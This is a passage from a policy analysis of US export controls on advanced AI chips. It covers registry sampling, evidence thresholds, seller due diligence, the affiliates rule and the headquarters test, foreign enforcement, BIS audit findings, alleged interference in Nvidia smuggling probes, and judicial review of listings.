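Officials can also look for missing chips without waiting for an alert. They do not have to examine every chip, provided that they choose the sample at random. Suppose a registry lists 10,000 chips and 5% of them are missing. The chance that one randomly chosen chip is present is 0.95, and the chance that all *n* chips in a sample are present is about 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one gap, that figure must be no more than 0.05:

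n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 = 58.4

A sample of 59 is therefore enough. It would also be enough for 100,000 chips, because the required sample size depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the total number.

Small losses are much harder to find. If 1% of the 10,000 chips are missing, officials need a sample of about 300. If a single eight-chip server is missing, they need about 3,100. Random checks can therefore expose a company that sells chips on a large scale, but they will usually miss an employee who sells one server.

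The calculation assumes that an inspector always notices when a chip is missing. If convincing dummies fool inspectors half the time, the sample has to grow from 59 to 119. The calculation also assumes that the register is accurate. If 1% of entries are out of date, a sample of 59 has a 45% chance of containing at least one harmless discrepancy.

Inspecting a random sample can also require a lot of travel. If the 10,000 chips are spread evenly over 50 data centres, a random sample of 59 will include chips at about 35 of them. This favours methods that need no visit, such as return requests and remote location checks. Officials could reserve visits for sites where chips do not respond to a location check or are returned late.

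### What the evidence can support

A discrepancy becomes stronger evidence as officials rule out innocent explanations, and each kind of refusal needs a different amount of proof. The table continues the Johor example. The thresholds are partly a matter of judgement, because the legal standards are not expressed as percentages.

| What officials know | What it could justify | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A single alert | Questions to the holder, or an end-use check | Most flagged buyers may be honest |
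| Eleven servers do not answer, and the holder's papers do not explain it | Refusing a pending licence application | BIS does not have to show wrongdoing |
| A visit finds 12 of the 40 servers missing, and the manager has no credible explanation | An Entity List entry | Specific facts give reasonable cause to see a significant risk |
| The holder also forged its stock records and is offering more servers for sale | A temporary denial order | Deliberate, covert conduct makes another violation likely |
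| The missing servers turn up in China, and sales records lead back to the holder | A fine, or denial of export privileges as a penalty | A violation is more likely than not |
| Messages and payments show which managers arranged the sale and knew it was illegal | Prosecution | A court could be sure of their guilt |

If the visit is inconclusive because the holder cannot show what happened to the servers, the Unverified List may be more suitable than the Entity List.

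Serial numbers are most valuable in the later stages of a case. Without them, a holder can claim that servers seized in Shenzhen came from somebody else. A registry would show the last confirmed holder, but because the servers may have been stolen, for example, prosecutors would still have to show who sold them and what that person knew.

A compulsory registry could also make the legal case much simpler. Under Huizenga's amendment, breaking any rule issued under the Act would violate the Export Control Reform Act. If Commerce made holders report every transfer, BIS could penalise a holder for failing to report one, even if nobody ever found the chips. This is probably a registry's main legal advantage over better investigation.

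In its cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the bill to lead BIS to deny more licences, but expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties. That seems plausible, since BIS can refuse a licence on evidence too weak for a conviction.

### Objections to a registry

A holder that has sold its chips can still report having them. BIS could require both parties to confirm each transfer, but a front company will confirm whatever its partner wants. BIS therefore has to compare the registry with information that the holder does not control, such as carriers' tracking data, makers' serial numbers and replies from the chips. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of export document checks as low, because a moderately resourced evader can defeat them. They rate on-site inspections, return requests and location checks highly,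 though these ratings are based on their own judgement, not on tests.

Smugglers can deceive inspectors too. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers, and that one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors can guard against this by checking the identity of the people they meet and switching on a sample of the chips. A real chip can sign a random number with its secret key, which a dummy cannot do. The same test exposes a holder who has borrowed someone else's chips for the inspection.

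Video inspections are cheaper, but a company could use AI to fake the footage. An inspector can make this harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular rack. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. This is a good criticism, because short notice would leave a company less time to build dummies.

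Inspections of registered sites will not find chips that were never registered, so BIS would still need tips, customs data and intelligence. International nuclear inspectors had this problem in Iraq in the late 1980s, when they concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme.

A registry might also miss older chips. Companies had bought many advanced chips before anyone proposed a registry, and some have changed hands several times. Huizenga's amendment ties its requirements to exports and transfers, so an old chip might enter the registry only when its owner next sells it lawfully. BIS could ask large data centres to declare their existing stock as a condition of new licences. But small traders who deal only in used servers would have little reason to cooperate, so gaps in an old chip's records would be poor evidence against its current owner.

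Companies may also worry that a registry would expose trade secrets. A rival could use a list of every chip a cloud company holds to see how fast and where the company is growing, and hackers would want the list too. But the government already keeps export declarations confidential, and the minimal record need not include prices, designs or customer data. A remote location check does not require access to the building. Countries with strict data laws may still object to sending such records to the US government, and the amendment directs Commerce to work out how its rules can apply in those countries.

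The Congressional Budget Office estimates that BIS would need only ten more employees and $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. The estimate covers writing the rules, handling licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but does not mention running a registry, which the bill leaves optional. For companies that need no licence, the office expects the cost of supplying information to stay below $214 million a year. It did not count the cost of requirements attached to a licence, so the full cost to industry could be higher.

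Location checks would be cheap by chip industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. Visits and return requests cost more per chip, which is another reason to use them selectively.

The hardest problem is a foreign holder that refuses to answer. US rules apply to the chips wherever they are, but BIS cannot search a holder's warehouse in Malaysia or seize its accounts without local help. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that BIS can trace chips through foreign companies without formal agreements with their governments, so they would use document checks mainly on American companies and their subsidiaries.

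BIS has some leverage over foreign holders, because it can make registry updates a condition of a licence and refuse to license more chips for a holder who stops reporting. A data centre that wants the next generation of chips will probably comply, but a trader who has sold everything and closed the office will not. The registry would still show who supplied that trader, and the supplier may have a business that would suffer if it were denied licences.

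## Making a refusal hold across companies and borders

US law treats information about licence applications as confidential, so BIS does not publish denials, and the customer's other suppliers normally do not hear of them. The buyer can therefore try another supplier. For a refusal to hold, every seller has to check who its customer is, and other governments have to act against people BIS cannot reach.

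### What a seller has to do

The US government combines the lists kept by BIS, the Treasury and the State Department in one searchable database, the Consolidated Screening List. A careful seller first checks the names of the buyer, any intermediary, the freight company and the end user against it. The seller also checks their addresses, because a new company in a listed company's office may be the same business.

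The seller then traces ownership. For an advanced chip, it needs to know where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, which can mean working through several holding companies in different countries.

If something about an order looks wrong and the seller cannot find an explanation, it can either turn the order down or apply for a licence and give BIS the facts.

If a customer goes on the Entity List after the seller has accepted an order, the seller has to hold any goods that now need a licence, tell its foreign branches and distributors, and block software updates that the listing covers. Repairs that need no controlled parts or software may continue, unless the customer is also under a denial order. The seller should keep the results of its checks with the sales records to show what it knew at the time.

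A seller that discovers it has supplied a restricted buyer can report itself under section 764.5 of the EAR. Doing so usually reduces the penalty, which may partly explain why Bosch paid much less than Applied Materials in proportion to its illegal sales. The seller still needs permission from BIS to service the goods.

### The warning signs of May 2025

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 red flags and seven checks for new customers. Ignoring the guidance is not an offence in itself, but a seller that overlooked an obvious red flag will find it hard to claim that it did not know where the chips were going.

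Red flags about a customer's premises and power supply are more informative than those about its past chip supplies, because fewer honest companies will trigger them. One supply flag applies to any customer that received no advanced chips before October 2022, and another to any that received some before then but many more since. Together these two describe almost every growing company in the AI business.

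Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer receives an order for 600 servers, each with eight H200 chips, from a new data-centre company in the Philippines. Advanced chips do not need a licence merely because they are going to the Philippines, so BIS will not review the sale unless the manufacturer finds another reason to apply for one. The table shows what the manufacturer learns.

| Finding | Why it matters | What could settle it |
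|---|---|---|
| The company dates from February 2026 | It has no history of buying advanced chips | Business licence, bank references and contracts with customers |
| Its address is a law firm's office | The office cannot be where the servers will run | The installation address, and a visit to it |
| Its parent is a holding company that does not name its owners | The ultimate parent may have its headquarters in China | Ownership records up to the ultimate parent |
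| The site has a 4-megawatt power supply | It may be unable to run all the servers | A contract for more power, or a second site |
| It will rent out the chips but will not say to whom | Chinese companies may be the real users | A written statement about its users' headquarters |

Nvidia's specifications give an eight-chip H200 server a maximum draw of about 10.2 kilowatts, so 600 of them need about 6.1 megawatts at full load. The site's power supply can run at most 392 at that load, even if cooling uses no power. It cannot support the other 208 servers, which hold 1,664 chips. The customer may be planning to extend the site or to sell the surplus servers.

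The manufacturer's next step depends on the answers. If the ultimate parent is a Japanese property company with a second site under construction, and the users are Philippine banks, the sale can go ahead without a licence. If the ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, the manufacturer needs a licence and will probably not get one. If the customer refuses to identify its owners, the manufacturer should not ship, because BIS treats unwillingness to answer as a possible red flag in itself.

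BIS recommends extra scrutiny for data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers containing advanced chips. That is roughly 980 H200 servers, or 7,800 chips. A diverter could stay below the threshold by splitting the chips among several small sites. The November 2026 limit on renting chips to Chinese companies is equivalent to only about one megawatt of H200 servers.

BIS also suggests that sellers get a signed certificate naming the end user and the installation site. A dishonest customer will sign one, so BIS also recommends visits or independent auditors. The certificate still has some value because a false statement to a supplier can be a crime in the customer's own country.

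If the manufacturer turns the customer down, the customer can try another. In this guidance, BIS does not ask sellers to warn their competitors, so the second seller has to discover the same facts for itself.

### Why a list of names leaks

A listing still applies to a company that changes its name, because it is the same legal person, but screening software may miss the new name until BIS adds it to the entry. A subsidiary or a newly formed company is a different legal person. Under the standard BIS normally applies to the Entity List, a listing covers a company's branches in the same country but not its "legally distinct" affiliates.

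BIS acknowledged the weakness of this standard in its affiliates rule of September 2025. It wrote in the Federal Register that it was concerned listed companies could create new foreign companies to deceive exporters, and that it had often had to publish further rules to list them. BIS is at a disadvantage because registering a company can take days, while listing one takes a proposal, a vote and a new regulation.

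Former managers of a listed company can also start a successor company with the same staff and customers, but with no shares in the old owner's name. Shared directors, premises or telephone numbers may reveal the connection. If the successor acts as a front for the listed company, a supplier that sells to it probably breaks the law. If it is a separate business run by the same people, BIS has to list it separately.

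Denial orders extend to other companies somewhat better than licence denials do. They normally bind a person's successors and agents when they act on that person's behalf, and BIS can add related persons to an order.

A listed company can evade the list by ordering through an intermediary with which it has no ownership link. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren describes how Huawei used a shell company to order potentially millions of advanced chips from TSMC. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, but the order was not in its name.

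The table takes a sale of H200 servers to a company in Japan and shows which rules would require a licence.

| Buyer in Japan | Existing Entity List entry | Headquarters test | 50% affiliates rule, if in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch of a listed Singaporean company | Probably not, because the branch is in another country | No | Not designed for branches |
| Subsidiary, 60% owned by a listed Singaporean company | No | No | Yes |
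| Subsidiary, wholly owned by an unlisted Chinese company | No | Yes | No |
| Independent company run by a listed company's former managers | No | No | No |
| Trader buying secretly for a listed company | Yes, because the listed company is the real recipient | Only if that company or its ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau | No |

BIS needs the affiliates rule only to cover the 60% subsidiary. To cover the former managers' company, it would have to add a new entry or notify suppliers individually. The trader is already covered, provided someone finds out who it is buying for.

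### The 50% affiliates rule

The affiliates rule restricts a foreign company if one or more parties on the Entity List own at least 50% of it. The same threshold applies to owners on the Military End-User List, which BIS also maintains, and to some owners under Treasury sanctions. BIS copied the threshold from the Treasury, which has long used it for sanctions.

Stakes held by different listed owners count together. In an example from Kharon, a company that sells screening data, listed company A owns 35% of company C and listed company B owns 15%, so C is restricted. C owns 50% of company D, so D is restricted too.

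- *Listed owners' share of C:* 35% + 15% = 50%.
- *Their indirect share of D:* 50% × 50% = 25%.

D is restricted even though the listed owners hold only a quarter of it indirectly, because the calculation starts again at each level. But if B sold one percentage point of its stake in C, neither C nor D would be restricted automatically. Owners therefore have an incentive to sell down to 49%. BIS treats a significant minority stake or shared board members as a red flag, and it asked for comments on whether to lower the threshold.

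The rule is based only on ownership, so it may not cover a company that a listed company controls through contracts or friendly directors. It also extends restrictions to a listed company's subsidiaries but not to its parent.

Under this rule, sellers could no longer treat the Consolidated Screening List as complete. A seller that knew of a listed owner but could not establish the size of the owner's stake would have to resolve the question, find a licence exception or apply for a licence. Liability is strict, so BIS can penalise a seller for an honest mistake. Large exporters can buy ownership data, but the data are least reliable for private companies in secretive jurisdictions, which are the companies a diverter would choose.

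The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and was suspended 42 days later. While it was in force, a temporary licence allowed some sales to affiliates to continue. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* connects the suspension to talks between Trump and Xi, after which China suspended its new restrictions on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets. The suspension applied to every country, not only China, according to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025).

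The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended it to 10 January 2027, so the "legally distinct" standard still applied in early December 2026. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) treats the extension as part of the trade truce. Unless BIS acts again, the affiliates rule will return in January, and exporters that have stopped collecting ownership data will have little time to prepare.

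Suspending the affiliates rule weakens controls on advanced chips less than it might seem to, because Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a licence anyway under the headquarters test. The rule would mainly add the subsidiaries of listed companies based elsewhere, such as Megaspeed, whose known affiliates BIS had to name individually. If Megaspeed set up a majority-owned subsidiary in Japan today, the subsidiary could buy advanced chips without a licence, unless it was acting as a front or had an ultimate parent in China.

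### Could Chinese subsidiaries buy chips without a licence?

The headquarters test was in doubt for a year. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement for the more powerful chips to another section of the EAR, where it became part of a worldwide licence requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, it did not make clear whether it would still enforce the older requirement that the rule had absorbed.

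On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explained that the non-enforcement policy had never covered sales to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In June, its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that this applied to servers too, the form in which most buyers receive their chips.

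Officials disagreed about whether BIS had clarified the law or changed it. Hawkins reports in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* that some believed BIS's decisions of May 2025 had made sales to Chinese subsidiaries in most countries legal until the new guidance appeared. An anonymous memo circulating in the government alleged that BIS had confirmed this to a company in a written opinion. A BIS official denied it, but said the agency was still checking its records for other written communications on the subject.

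Quartz (2026) quotes a BIS spokesperson as saying the licence requirements have "been in place since 2023". Some companies had acted on that view by applying for licences to ship Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers also saw the guidance as more of a clarification than a new restriction.

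BIS has the better case on the text alone. The requirement stayed in the regulations throughout, and an announcement about enforcement does not repeal a regulation. But exporters could not easily tell which parts of a single paragraph BIS still meant to enforce. The guidance also let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". BIS would have had less need to say this if everyone had understood that the earlier sales were illegal.

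Nobody has shown how much the uncertainty mattered. Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* quotes Chris McGuire, the former official who later questioned the Megaspeed listing, as saying Chinese companies had bought such chips, "very likely at scale". Hawkins found it unclear whether any such sales had taken place. Nvidia called the gap a "social media story" and said its partners had never relied on it. Nvidia and AMD faced separate controls on their own sales to Chinese customers anywhere, so the dispute mainly concerned the companies that build Nvidia and AMD chips into servers.

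FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, criticised the guidance for adding no new means of enforcement, such as a requirement that chip makers ensure their products do not reach Chinese subsidiaries abroad. The November 2026 rule has since restated the headquarters test and required exporters to investigate ownership. The rule makes the law clear for new sales, but a supplier accused over a sale in early 2026 could still argue that it had no fair warning.

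Warren's letter concerns a related gap for chip plants. A January 2025 rule required the plants to presume that certain chips were controlled, but the licence requirement itself came from the Diffusion Rule. Warren argued that without the Diffusion Rule, TSMC could again supply an unvetted company in Singapore or Malaysia. A BIS official also denied that this gap existed. The November rule closes the route through those two countries, since exports to both now need licences. A front company in a country with no licence requirement might still obtain chips if the plant failed to discover its real owner.

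### What Malaysia and Singapore can do

BIS can forbid a Malaysian trader to ship servers to China, but it must rely on Malaysia's customs officers to open the crates in a Malaysian port because it cannot send its own.

On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of US origin needed a permit, with immediate effect. The requirement also covers chips that pass through Malaysia. The ministry relied on a provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 for goods that are not on Malaysia's control list. It requires anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that such goods will be misused to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them.

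The permit rule gives local officials their own grounds to stop a shipment, without having to prove a violation of American law. A trader with no business in the United States therefore has as much to fear from them as a large company does. The rule does not cover sales between Malaysian companies, which are covered only by US controls on in-country transfers. The phrase "US origin" also fits Nvidia chips made in Taiwan poorly, although the rule would have little purpose if it excluded them.

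Singapore's government told parliament in February 2025 that it was not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but would not tolerate businesses that used Singapore to evade them. It does enforce multilateral controls. A company may therefore break US export law in Singapore without committing a Singaporean export offence.

Later that month, Singaporean prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The law minister said the servers might contain Nvidia chips. They had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and investigators were trying to find out whether Malaysia was their final destination. This type of fraud carries a maximum sentence of 20 years in prison.

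Prosecutors in Singapore can build a fraud case on a false statement in the customer's certificate to a supplier, without having to enforce the American licence requirement. Singapore can also arrest suspects, search their offices and obtain their bank records, none of which BIS can do there on its own. But fraud requires that the supplier was deceived, so Singapore would need a different charge if the seller knew the truth and sold the servers anyway.

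### Sharing refusals between governments

A buyer refused in one country can try an exporter in another. To address this, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 42 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, notify each other of refusals. For the more sensitive dual-use goods, a member reports each refusal individually, preferably within 30 days and no later than 60. For other dual-use goods on the agreed list, members report totals twice a year.

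A notice warns other governments about a buyer but does not bind them, so a member may approve a sale that another has refused. If the goods are on the sensitive list and the refusal is less than three years old, the approving member must inform the others.

Exchanging refusals through the Wassenaar Arrangement helps only a little with advanced chips. The United States created the 3A090 control on its own, so other members do not have to exchange refusals under it unless the goods are also on the Wassenaar list for another reason. Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and China are not members. New chip controls are hard to add because decisions need consensus and Russia is a member.

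The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation requires a member state that refuses an export licence to notify the other member states and the European Commission. Before another member state grants a licence, it must check for valid refusals of an essentially identical transaction, meaning an item with essentially the same characteristics for the same end user or consignee. If it approves the sale anyway, it must inform the others and explain its decision.

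Suppose Dutch officials refuse to license a controlled computer for a company in Dubai, and the company then orders the same model in Germany. The German licensing authority has to check for the Dutch refusal before it decides. BIS cannot make this check happen by itself, especially if the computer has too little American content to fall under the EAR. Sharing refusals informs other governments about a buyer, but the company in Dubai could order through a new firm, and the German authority would then have to recognise that the customer was the same.

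### Japan's export bans

Some governments can also bar a domestic company from exporting. Under Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry can impose an export ban of up to three years on anyone who has exported controlled goods without permission. The ban can cover particular goods or destinations.

The best-known example is Toshiba Machine, which had used false export papers to sell the Soviet Union machine tools for making submarine propellers. In 1987 the Japanese government barred it from exporting to communist countries for a year. The case caused outrage in the United States, and Japan raised the maximum ban from one year to three.

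A Japanese ban can cover goods that contain no American technology, and Japanese customs can enforce it at the port. Since a 2017 amendment, the ministry has also been able to bar the people responsible from taking charge of the same business at another company, which makes it harder to evade a ban through a successor company.

The Japanese ban is narrower than an American denial order in that it restricts the offender's exports but does not forbid everyone else to supply, finance or service the offender. A banned trader could presumably still buy advanced chips in Japan and use them there. If BIS issued a denial order against the same trader, foreign suppliers would also have to stop supplying it, so the two measures would work better together.

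### Objections to US rules applied abroad

In its May 2025 guidance, BIS warned that it might list foreign companies for training AI models that could support Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, even if they had violated no export rule. In an objection that has little to do with smuggling, Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administrations AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* compares this threat to a "secondary sanction", a penalty on foreigners for dealings outside US jurisdiction. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) makes a similar point about companies that lack the knowledge a violation requires.

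Defenders usually argue that no foreign company has a right to American goods, and that the United States may refuse to supply a company whose conduct threatens its security. This argument is convincing when the listing only stops further American exports, but less convincing when the goods go from a Taiwanese plant to a Malaysian customer, because Washington is then restricting trade between two other countries. The buyer may have agreed in its purchase contract to follow US rules, but a later owner of the same chips may have made no such agreement.

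China rejects the restrictions altogether, and companies with business there can face conflicting demands. In May 2025 its commerce ministry warned that anyone who implemented new American guidance against using Huawei's AI chips might be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. If BIS told a Southeast Asian data centre operator to cut off its Chinese customers, the operator could similarly have to choose between risking its supply of Nvidia chips and risking its Chinese business.

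A government that regards an American rule as illegitimate can refuse to schedule end-use checks for BIS or share company records with it. Local officials have more reason to cooperate when diversion also breaks their own laws, for example if someone lied to a supplier or shipped chips without a Malaysian permit.

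## Late, wrong and blocked decisions

BIS can act too late, after the chips have gone. Its leaders can block a case that investigators want to pursue, and it can refuse a licence to a company that has done nothing wrong. Outsiders will struggle to tell a slow case from a blocked one, since neither produces a decision.

### Staff, money and checks

BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions, a budget of $122 million and 25 officials overseas in fiscal year 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that these officials had more cases and leads than they could handle (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He asked for 669 positions, $301 million and 65 officials overseas for the following year.

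The unit had already grown, and it received $87 million in fiscal year 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. But in March 2025 the White House budget office withheld $20 million from BIS, about a tenth of the agency's budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

It is hard to say whether 669 is the right number. GAO found in 2025 that BIS had made no bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016 and could not show how it had worked out its staffing needs. BIS may have improved its planning since then.

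Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). On average that seems right, since their unit brought in $192 million in penalties in fiscal year 2025. But large fines come from companies that can pay them, such as Cadence, and a trader who smuggles chips through a shell company may have no money. If Congress judged BIS by its fines, BIS would have less reason to pursue small smugglers.

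BIS carried out 1,840 end-use checks across all controlled goods in fiscal year 2025, up from 1,509 in 2023. Nobody publishes a count of the sites that hold advanced chips, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) lists about 500 large AI systems and estimates that they made up 10–20% of the world's capacity. The number of sites is therefore probably in the thousands. If 1,000 are outside the United States and China, visiting each twice a year would take 2,000 checks, more than BIS carried out for all goods in fiscal year 2025.

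### Checks that nobody finished

Even the checks that BIS orders do not always take place. BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks on exports to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), 99 of these were still open at the time of the audit, including 23 that officials had never carried out. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the problem from the auditors.

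The auditors also point out that in fiscal year 2024 BIS selected fewer than one in 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong for a check. Most exports are ordinary goods, so this low rate is less serious than the 23 missing checks, which were for shipments BIS had already judged worth a visit.

In 13 cases BIS staff had not added Chinese companies with bad check results to an internal watch list, which flags a company when someone applies for a licence to supply it. A licensing officer could therefore have approved the next sale without knowing about the problem. BIS accepted the auditors' recommendations but rejected their conclusion that it had "not taken adequate action", arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement.

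An earlier audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), found similar weaknesses in checks related to Russia and Belarus. BIS staff searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, and while one employee looked at the previous 12 months, another went back five years. Officials could not complete 94 of the checks. BIS put the company on the watch list promptly in 26 of these cases, did so at least two months late in 53 (the longest delay was 706 days), and never did so in 15.

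BIS blamed the workload that followed the new Russia sanctions. More staff would help with that, but part of the problem is that BIS's case system cannot send reminders when a check is overdue, so supervisors have to open the records one by one. In 2020 the same auditors had asked for proper procedures, but BIS responded with guides that explained only how to enter data.

Investigations are even slower, and BIS generally takes four to five years to close a case. If a trader diverts a server in January 2027, a penalty might follow in 2031, when the chips inside will be several generations old. This delay is a strong reason to use listings and temporary orders in the meantime.

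### The reported interference in chip cases

Dozens of Commerce Department investigations into suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*, published on 3 December 2026. Investigators were reportedly so frustrated by interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI.

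The account rests on four people familiar with BIS's enforcement arm, and Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026) summarises their statements. One said that "50 or 60 investigations" into companies that handled Nvidia chips were cut back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. A Commerce official said that cases against some high-volume exporters "just went away". A former law enforcement official said that the Super Micro case also began at BIS, and that investigators do not normally bring in another agency unless they are stuck.

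A spokesman for Lutnick called any allegation of interference "completely false". Nvidia did not respond to CBS. In July, Kessler had cited the Super Micro indictment as a success that BIS agents helped to obtain, which is consistent with both the allegation and the denial.

The evidence is serious but incomplete. The sources are anonymous, some have left the government and may have grievances, and no case files are public. A year without progress on a case is also not unusual at an agency that needs four or five years to finish one. Former officials complained of "chaos" and "micromanaging" in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*, published in November, so bad management may explain some of the delay.

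Raw Story cites a Bloomberg report that from the summer of 2025 BIS staff had to send all requests concerning Nvidia through Kessler. Investigators depend on Nvidia's sales records to trace chips, so the rule gave one political appointee the means to hold up many cases at once, though it could have had an innocent purpose, such as sparing the company duplicate requests. Records of who stopped each case, when and why would do the most to settle the matter.

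Congress is trying to get such records. Lutnick agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December but then withdrew. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, threatened to compel him to appear and ordered that documents on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro be preserved (*US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). Lutnick then agreed to a sworn interview on 17 December, which became a public hearing after senators objected to a closed session (Faisal, *Lutnick Agrees to Public Testimony on Nvidia Chips*, 2026).

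Some lawmakers have gone further and suggested taking export controls away from Lutnick, withholding money from his department or removing him from office (Mollman, 2026, *Howard Lutnick's Nvidia testimony*). The White House says President Trump has complete confidence in him. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, which will make it easier for them to demand documents. Withholding money would be a poor remedy if the cuts reached BIS, because they would hurt the investigators who, according to CBS, were trying to pursue the cases.

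### Protecting a case from being blocked

One proposed safeguard is to reward people who report violations. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that result from their information and protect them from retaliation. On a fine of $20 million, the reward would be $2 million to $6 million. That could well persuade warehouse managers or sales clerks, who often know where servers really went, to report a violation.

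But the reward depends on a fine, so it is worth little to someone who reports a front company that has no money. BIS would also run the programme, so a tip about a blocked case would go to the agency that had blocked it. The bill would be a better safeguard against interference if the Justice Department and Commerce's inspector general automatically received a copy of each tip.

Departments could also share decisions. The Entity List already works this way, yet the Megaspeed listing took 17 months, so a vote is not enough if one department controls its timing. No committee votes, though, on whether BIS should close an investigation. Taking a case to the FBI gets around an obstacle at Commerce, and seems to have led to charges in the Super Micro case. But the FBI cannot refuse a licence or list a company, so the buyer may keep receiving chips while the criminal case proceeds.

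### What a mistaken refusal costs

BIS can also act against the wrong company. Suppose a Malaysian cloud company has 2,000 H200 chips and has paid a deposit on 100 more servers. It rents an office from a landlord who also works for a smuggler, and BIS lists the company as part of the smuggler's network. The new servers will not arrive, and the company may have to try to recover the deposit from its supplier. It will have trouble buying American spare parts. Its bank may cut off credit even though the listing does not require this, and customers will leave if they doubt that it can buy the next generation of chips.

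If BIS corrects the mistake a year later, the company will still have lost its customers and its place in the queue. The Export Control Reform Act provides no compensation. A mistaken denial order would be worse, because the company could not even sell its existing servers to pay its debts. A mistaken licence denial usually does less harm, but the buyer may find it hard to respond because BIS sends its reasons to the seller who applied.

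A listed company may see almost none of the evidence against it. The published notice often explains the listing of a whole group of companies in one or two sentences, and the committee's file may contain intelligence reports. This secrecy matters more as officials rely more on data to find suspects, because many of the buyers that an alert system flags will be honest.

Nobody knows how often BIS lists the wrong company, but it can correct a listing quickly when it wants to. In October 2025 it listed Chinese units of the American distributor Arrow Electronics over components found in drones used by Iran-backed groups. Within about two weeks, Arrow announced that BIS would remove the units from the list. A small Malaysian company without lawyers in Washington would be unlikely to get such a quick response.

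### What the courts can review

People who think a federal agency has treated them unfairly can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a court can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of BIS's decisions from that law, with penalties the main exception.

The textile company Changji Esquel tested how much court review is left. BIS listed it in July 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang, which its owner denied. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington considered only whether Commerce had clearly exceeded its powers. The company argued that the Act did not allow listings for human rights abuses inside China, but the court found no clear violation and declined to suspend the listing. It did not have to decide whether anyone had used forced labour. A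 chip trader who denies diverting chips would face the same difficulty, because that is also a dispute about facts.

The phone maker Xiaomi did much better in court in 2021 because the ordinary law applied. The Defense Department had put it on a separate list of Chinese military companies, which barred Americans from investing in it. The department justified the listing mainly by citing Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award its founder had received in China. A judge suspended the restrictions, noting that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award, including the heads of an infant formula company. The government agreed to remove Xiaomi from the list two months later.

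The government can still win under ordinary review. In September 2025 a judge of the same court upheld the Defense Department's listing of the drone maker DJI as a Chinese military company, rejecting several of the department's reasons but finding others sufficient. Xiaomi's case suggests that courts mainly overturn decisions based on very weak evidence.

A company can also invoke the Constitution, which forbids the government to take property without due process. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a Chinese-owned American company had to give up wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. The appeals court held that the government should first have shown the company the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. A company in Singapore with no property or presence in the United States generally cannot claim due process. Even an American company might find the precedent hard to use, because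 a refusal to let it export takes away future business, not property it already has.

### Speed and secrecy against reasons and appeal

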